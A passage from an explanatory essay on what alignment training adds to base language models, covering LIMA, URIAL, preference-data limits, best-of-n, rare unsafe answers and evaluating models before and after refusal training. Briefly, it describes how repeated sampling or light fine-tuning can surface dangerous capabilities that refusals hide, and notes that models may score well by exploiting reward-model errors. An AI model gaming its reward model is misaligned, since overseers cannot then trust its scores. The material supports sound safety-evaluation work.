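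The fourth step leaves out supervised fine-tuning. WebGPT's best-of-64 was flat relative to a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so the result does not show how much those demonstrations added to the base model.

There may be no single way to divide the credit between training stages. Suppose a base model succeeds on 5% of prompts, supervised fine-tuning raises this to 50%, and preference training then raises it to 80%. Preference training seems to have added 30 points. But if preference training came first and did nothing because the base model couldn't yet follow instructions, fine-tuning would get credit for all 75 points.

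### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a well-known earlier version of the fourth step, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They then compared its answers to 300 prompts, one answer per prompt, with those of other models. People rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4 and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Zhou and colleagues also examined 50 answers more closely and judged that half were excellent and six failed to meet the request.

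DaVinci003 and LIMA started from different pretrained models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of RLHF. LIMA's training examples also reflected a good deal of human preference. Four hundred came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where Zhou and colleagues took the top answer to each question and required a score of at least ten from users' votes. They also trained one copy of a 7B model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT rated the first copy's answers half a point higher on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind made little difference. People's judgements of quality therefore helped even without a reward model.

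Later in 2023, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tried to replace alignment training with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, described in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, gives a base model instructions and three worked examples. With this prompt, strong base models matched or beat versions trained with supervised fine-tuning or RLHF. The examples imitated the structured, polite style that people tend to prefer, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had learned through their own alignment training.

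Lin and colleagues also looked at which words alignment changes. They had Llama 2's 7B chat model write answers to 1,000 prompts, then checked how the base model ranked each token the chat model chose. The base model ranked the chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the rest were words of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot".

The figures overstate how similar the two models are, because the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written. The remaining 7.8% of tokens can also together make a large difference. A 200-token answer would contain about 16 of them, and a token that the base model ranks fourth or lower has a probability of at most one in four. The chance that the base model makes all 16 choices is then less than one in four billion. This doesn't measure the best the base model can do, because it may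 reach an equally good answer in other words.

Stylistic words can be important too. An answer to a dangerous request will probably be a refusal if it opens with "I cannot" and probably give help if it opens with "Sure", so the first word or two can matter more for safety than the rest of the answer.

### Style levels off, accuracy keeps rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that post-training (all the training after pretraining) teaches more than style. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasingly large sets of examples and scored them on tests with definite answers. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task.

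They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. On school mathematics and on questions that need several facts, formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

In another test, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using the judging prompt from *LIMA*, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. We would learn very little about mathematical ability from a best-of-64 experiment that used such a judge to select answers.

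These results count against the idea that a few examples are enough. They don't show that fine-tuning improved the best the model can do, because Raghavendra and colleagues report accuracy on single answers. A model with a 14.7% chance of solving each problem on any attempt would solve nearly all of them within 64 attempts. They also tested supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. In a later summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, Raghavendra says that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reason in steps, and preference training then makes the reasoning more accurate.

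Lambert takes a position between the two. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), from his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already in the base model. His group raised the average score of a small model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 by changing the later training and leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. But he rejects the word "superficial", because the right data can greatly change a model's performance and behaviour. He points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics prompts can beat supervised training on millions of examples, which makes sense if the base model already had the skill and needed only practice using it.

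Lambert grants that post-training can also teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. His evidence doesn't settle that question. A model could learn quickly from a few thousand prompts because it already had the skill, or because it had learned the component skills in pretraining and could combine them with a little practice. Only the first explanation fits the idea that training merely selects from what the model can already do. Measuring pass@k before training would help distinguish the two explanations.

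### How much information does a model need to be given?

Much of this dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. They ask how short a computer program can be if it has access to a model's weights $\theta$ and must reach a score of at least $\delta$ on a task $T$:

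$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\big\{\mathrm{len}(P):\ \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\big\}$$

$P_\theta$ is the program $P$ running with access to the model. $P$ might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or extra weights, all of which count toward its length in bits. The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program, a short one is enough if it can use a pretrained model.

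Some of the programs are very short. One of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the GSM8K score of Olmo3 32B, the largest of the three pretrained models in the study, to 72.2%. Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

SmolLM3, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, levelled off at 58.4% on GSM8K and needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to get there. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and making the program longer than about a kilobyte hardly helped. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. However, the post-training data included GSM8K training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

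None of the programs tested got the pretrained model to 82.8%, so the rise from 58.4% also involves more than shortening the program needed for the same performance. A better program may exist, because nobody can compute the shortest program exactly and every measured length is only an upper bound.

A short program isn't necessarily easy to find. Six bits are enough to pick one answer out of 64, but someone has to know which six bits. The program's measured length doesn't include the training data and computing power used to find it. Human judgements can therefore be essential to a gain even if the final adaptation is very small.

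Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the target score $\delta$ to answer both Raghavendra and Lambert, who took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance. Under the new definition, a model can reach a good score with half a kilobyte and still need gigabytes for the last few points. This reconciles the findings but weakens the hypothesis, which no longer rules out large gains from more post-training.

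### Judging an answer is easier than writing one

If a model could already tell which of its answers were good, even the standard for choosing among them might come from pretraining. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which a model scores its own answers without outside feedback. Such training can't add information, so any improvement must come from making better use of what the model already has.

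One simple score for an answer is the probability that the model gives it. Calculating this for a finished answer is easy, but finding the answer with the highest probability can be very hard. Suppose a model starts an answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it has ten equally likely ways to finish, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. After "B" it finishes in one particular way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely token at each step therefore produces one of the 6% answers and misses the 36% answer.

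Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" in a different sense from the one used so far. They mean moving probability towards the answers a model is most certain of, whether or not those answers are good. To test how often they are good, the researchers drew 50 answers from each of seven models on six sets of questions and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. Accuracy was higher than when choosing the likeliest token at each step in 24 of the 42 combinations of model and question set, and lower in 18. The changes ranged from a 15% fall to a 127% rise.

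The models' certainty was therefore a useful standard in some cases and misleading in others. Some of that certainty may also have come from earlier alignment training, since GPT-3.5, one of the seven models, had already been through RLHF. A direct test would train one copy of a base model on its own scores and another on scores from a reward model fitted to human preferences. The difference between them would estimate what the preference data added.

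In their theory, fine-tuning on the samples the model scores highest works as well as any method can, provided the starting model gives the best answers often enough. A reinforcement learning method that explores as it trains can succeed without meeting that condition. So in theory, the starting model's samples don't strictly limit what reinforcement learning can find, even when the model scores its own answers.

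Reinforcement learning can also improve a language model more than direct training on the same human preferences does. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) compares two ways to use a set of preferences. The first applies DPO directly to the pairs that people judged. The second fits a reward model to those pairs, then has the language model write new answers for the reward model to rank. In theory, the second method should have no advantage, because the new answers add no human judgements. If the language model and the reward model can represent the same preferences and training is perfect, both methods produce the same final model.

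The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts by both routes, using the same starting model, human data and training algorithm. For the two-stage route, they drew 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model and used the top and bottom ones as a new pair for DPO. With GPT-4o as judge, the two-stage route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they cut the amount of preference data.

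*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* attributes this to a gap between judging and generating. A rule for recognising a good summary may be simpler than a procedure for writing one, so a model can learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the ways of writing that score well under some simple rule. The paper supports this explanation with an experiment in which a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of n summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the language model.

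The explanation also predicts no benefit when judging is no easier than writing. The researchers tested this with two-word summaries, and the two-stage route gained about one percentage point at most. They also tested a reward for overlap with a reference summary written by a person. A model has to know the reference to judge that overlap, and if it knows the reference, it can write it out. The two-stage route gained nothing in this test.

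Some of the gain from RLHF comes from the reinforcement learning stage, even though that stage adds no human data. It uses a standard for judging answers, which a model can learn easily, to teach a way of writing that is harder to learn directly. The experiments cover one main task and rather small models, and the win rates don't show whether the best answers improved along with the ordinary ones.

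Training captures only part of the gain available from a reward model. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO training with best-of-n on four reasoning and coding tests, using the same reward model for both. Best-of-n improved results considerably more. With four samples per prompt and a 9B reward model, PPO raised a 9B model's accuracy on MATH from 48.2% to 51.4%. The reward model was trained partly on labels of right and wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference data.

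Hou and colleagues also found that larger language models gained less when the size of the reward model stayed fixed. A stronger language model may need a more accurate reward model, in which case improving the preference data or the reward model would help it more than further reinforcement learning. But larger models also start with higher scores, which leaves them less room to gain.

### What comparisons leave out

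Preference data can also misdirect training. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave a model far from the best it could be, because comparisons record which answer is better but not by how much.

Suppose a model has two ways to solve problems. The direct method scores 1 on nine problems out of ten and 0 on the tenth, an average of 0.90. The careful method, which checks its work and goes back when something looks wrong, scores 0.95 on all ten. If the model can't tell in advance which problem is the hard one, it should always use the careful method. But a person who compares the two answers to each problem will prefer the direct one nine times out of ten.

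No algorithm can reliably identify the method with the higher average score from the comparisons alone. If the direct method had scored 0.94 on the tenth problem instead of 0, every comparison would have come out the same way, but its average would have been 0.994, making it the right choice.

Zhao and colleagues generalise this by treating a language model as a fixed set of $m$ circuits, each a different way of answering. Post-training only changes which circuit handles which query. When there are far more possible queries than circuits, they show that for any pretrained model and any way of learning from comparisons, some measure of quality exists for which

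$$\frac{\text{best achievable average quality}}{\text{average quality after preference training}}\;\ge\;c\,\sqrt{m}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The more ways of answering a model has, the more the missing information can cost.

This is a worst case, and it need not arise under the kind of noise that RLHF usually assumes. Under that model, the Bradley-Terry formula, people are nearly indifferent between answers of similar quality and more consistent when one is much better. In the example, they would prefer the direct answer 51% of the time on each easy problem and the careful answer 72% of the time on the hard one. The careful method then wins slightly more than half the comparisons across all ten problems, so training favours the right method. Zhao and colleagues doubt that disagreements between real labellers reflect the size of a difference so reliably, and they show that the problem returns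 under another common model of noise.

Some evidence suggests that their example is realistic. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one that backtracked and one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Human labellers might choose differently, but if they also favour answers without backtracking, RLHF would make a useful method rarer. The trained model could then do worse on hard problems even with 64 attempts, since few of them would backtrack.

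The theorem can't be used to show that post-training only selects, because it assumes this. Zhao and colleagues base the assumption on other work, including the RLVR study by Yue and colleagues. If training can also build new ways of answering, as some of the results on long tasks suggest, the bound doesn't apply as it stands.

They also describe a remedy that takes fairly little extra labeling, in which people score some answers as well as compare them. The number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of $m$, so going from a thousand circuits to a million would multiply it by four. In the example, one score of 0 for the direct answer to the hard problem would provide most of the information missing from the comparisons.

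### The worst answer in a million

Even if training only changes how often a model gives answers it could already give, the change can be very valuable. Best-of-n measures the top of a model's range, and many safety problems are at the bottom. If one answer in a batch of 64 is dangerous, a good selector discards it, and the batch scores as well as one with no dangerous answers. A user who asks only once has no selector to discard a dangerous answer.

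The table shows what different rates of bad answers mean. The last column gives the number of answers a tester would have to check, without finding a bad one, to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than stated.

| Rate of bad answers | At least one in 64 answers | Expected in a million answers | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 10,000 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 100 | about 30,000 |
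| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 1 | about 3 million |

Reducing bad answers from one in 100 to one in 10,000 removes 99% of the harm but may not change the best-of-64 score at all. At the lower rate, a service that answers a million queries would still give about 100 bad answers. A user who wants a bad answer can also keep asking, and after 10,000 tries would have a 63% chance of getting at least one.

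A model whose answers are good on average can still give unsafe ones. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests. LIMA answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but it answered unsafely on four of the ten with malicious intent.

Meta looked at the tail more directly for *Llama 2* by comparing two versions of the chat model from partway through development. One version's RLHF stage included adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke unsafe answers, and the other's did not. Meta's safety reward model scored both versions' answers to a set of safety prompts. The version trained with adversarial prompts scored higher overall, and fewer of its answers fell in the long tail near zero.

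This is evidence that preference training can remove bad answers when the training prompts elicit them. But a reward model of the same kind guided the training, so some answers may have scored well by exploiting its errors. A thinner tail on a chart also can't show that bad answers have become very rare. A tester needs tens of thousands of answers, and a judge that seldom mislabels safe ones, to tell a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, false alarms will outnumber real failures by about ten to one.

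An average rate of misbehavior also doesn't show which queries are dangerous. Suppose two models each misbehave once in 10,000 answers. The first has that chance of misbehaving on every query, while the second always misbehaves on one query in 10,000 and never on the others. Drawing 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 test queries would produce about 100 failures from the first model. For the second, there is a 90% chance that the test would include none of the queries that trigger misbehavior and so would find no failures.

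*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore looks at each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to it. The highest probability tends to rise as a test includes more queries, and the researchers forecast how far it will rise in deployment by fitting an extreme-value distribution, a standard tool for predicting record highs such as floods. Suppose the highest probability is one in 100,000 among 1,000 queries and one in 10,000 among 10,000 queries. If the pattern continued, a million queries would probably include one that produces the behaviour once in 100 attempts.

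The forecast fails if the test queries differ from the ones people later send. The researchers hope that past queries will often be representative, and suggest tracking the highest probability during deployment to update the forecast. They also mention searching for queries that trigger the behaviour, which may find rare failures sooner but doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

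### Testing a model before and after alignment training

If alignment training mostly changes how often a model gives certain answers, one answer from the finished model is weak evidence of what it can do. A model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000 may still be able to carry it out. Testers therefore learn more about dangerous capabilities by also testing the model before it is trained to refuse.

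The base model may fail a question by continuing it instead of answering it. A URIAL-style prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning can fix that. The half-kilobyte program that brought Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K shows how much a test without such help could underestimate a model.

This matters most when a developer releases a model's weights, since anyone can then fine-tune it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to assess how much easier the weights make an unsafe task. In practice, the measure can show that a dangerous ability is easy to bring out, but it can't prove that the ability is hard to bring out, because someone may later find a shorter program.

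Reinforcement learning can enable a model to complete some long tasks that it almost never completed before, so developers should repeat their tests after training and include long tasks. They should also test the trained model at the temperature that works best for it and allow more than one attempt per task. Otherwise, they could mistake a loss of variety in its answers for a loss of ability.

The number of attempts an evaluation should allow depends on who might misuse the model. If a program can check the result, such as whether code breaks into a test system, an attacker can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, so pass@k at large k is the relevant measure. Someone who wants instructions for a dangerous experiment but can't tell which ones are good would gain much less from 64 conflicting answers. The model can help that person much more once its single-answer success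 rate rises from 5% to 50%, even though pass@64 was already 96%.
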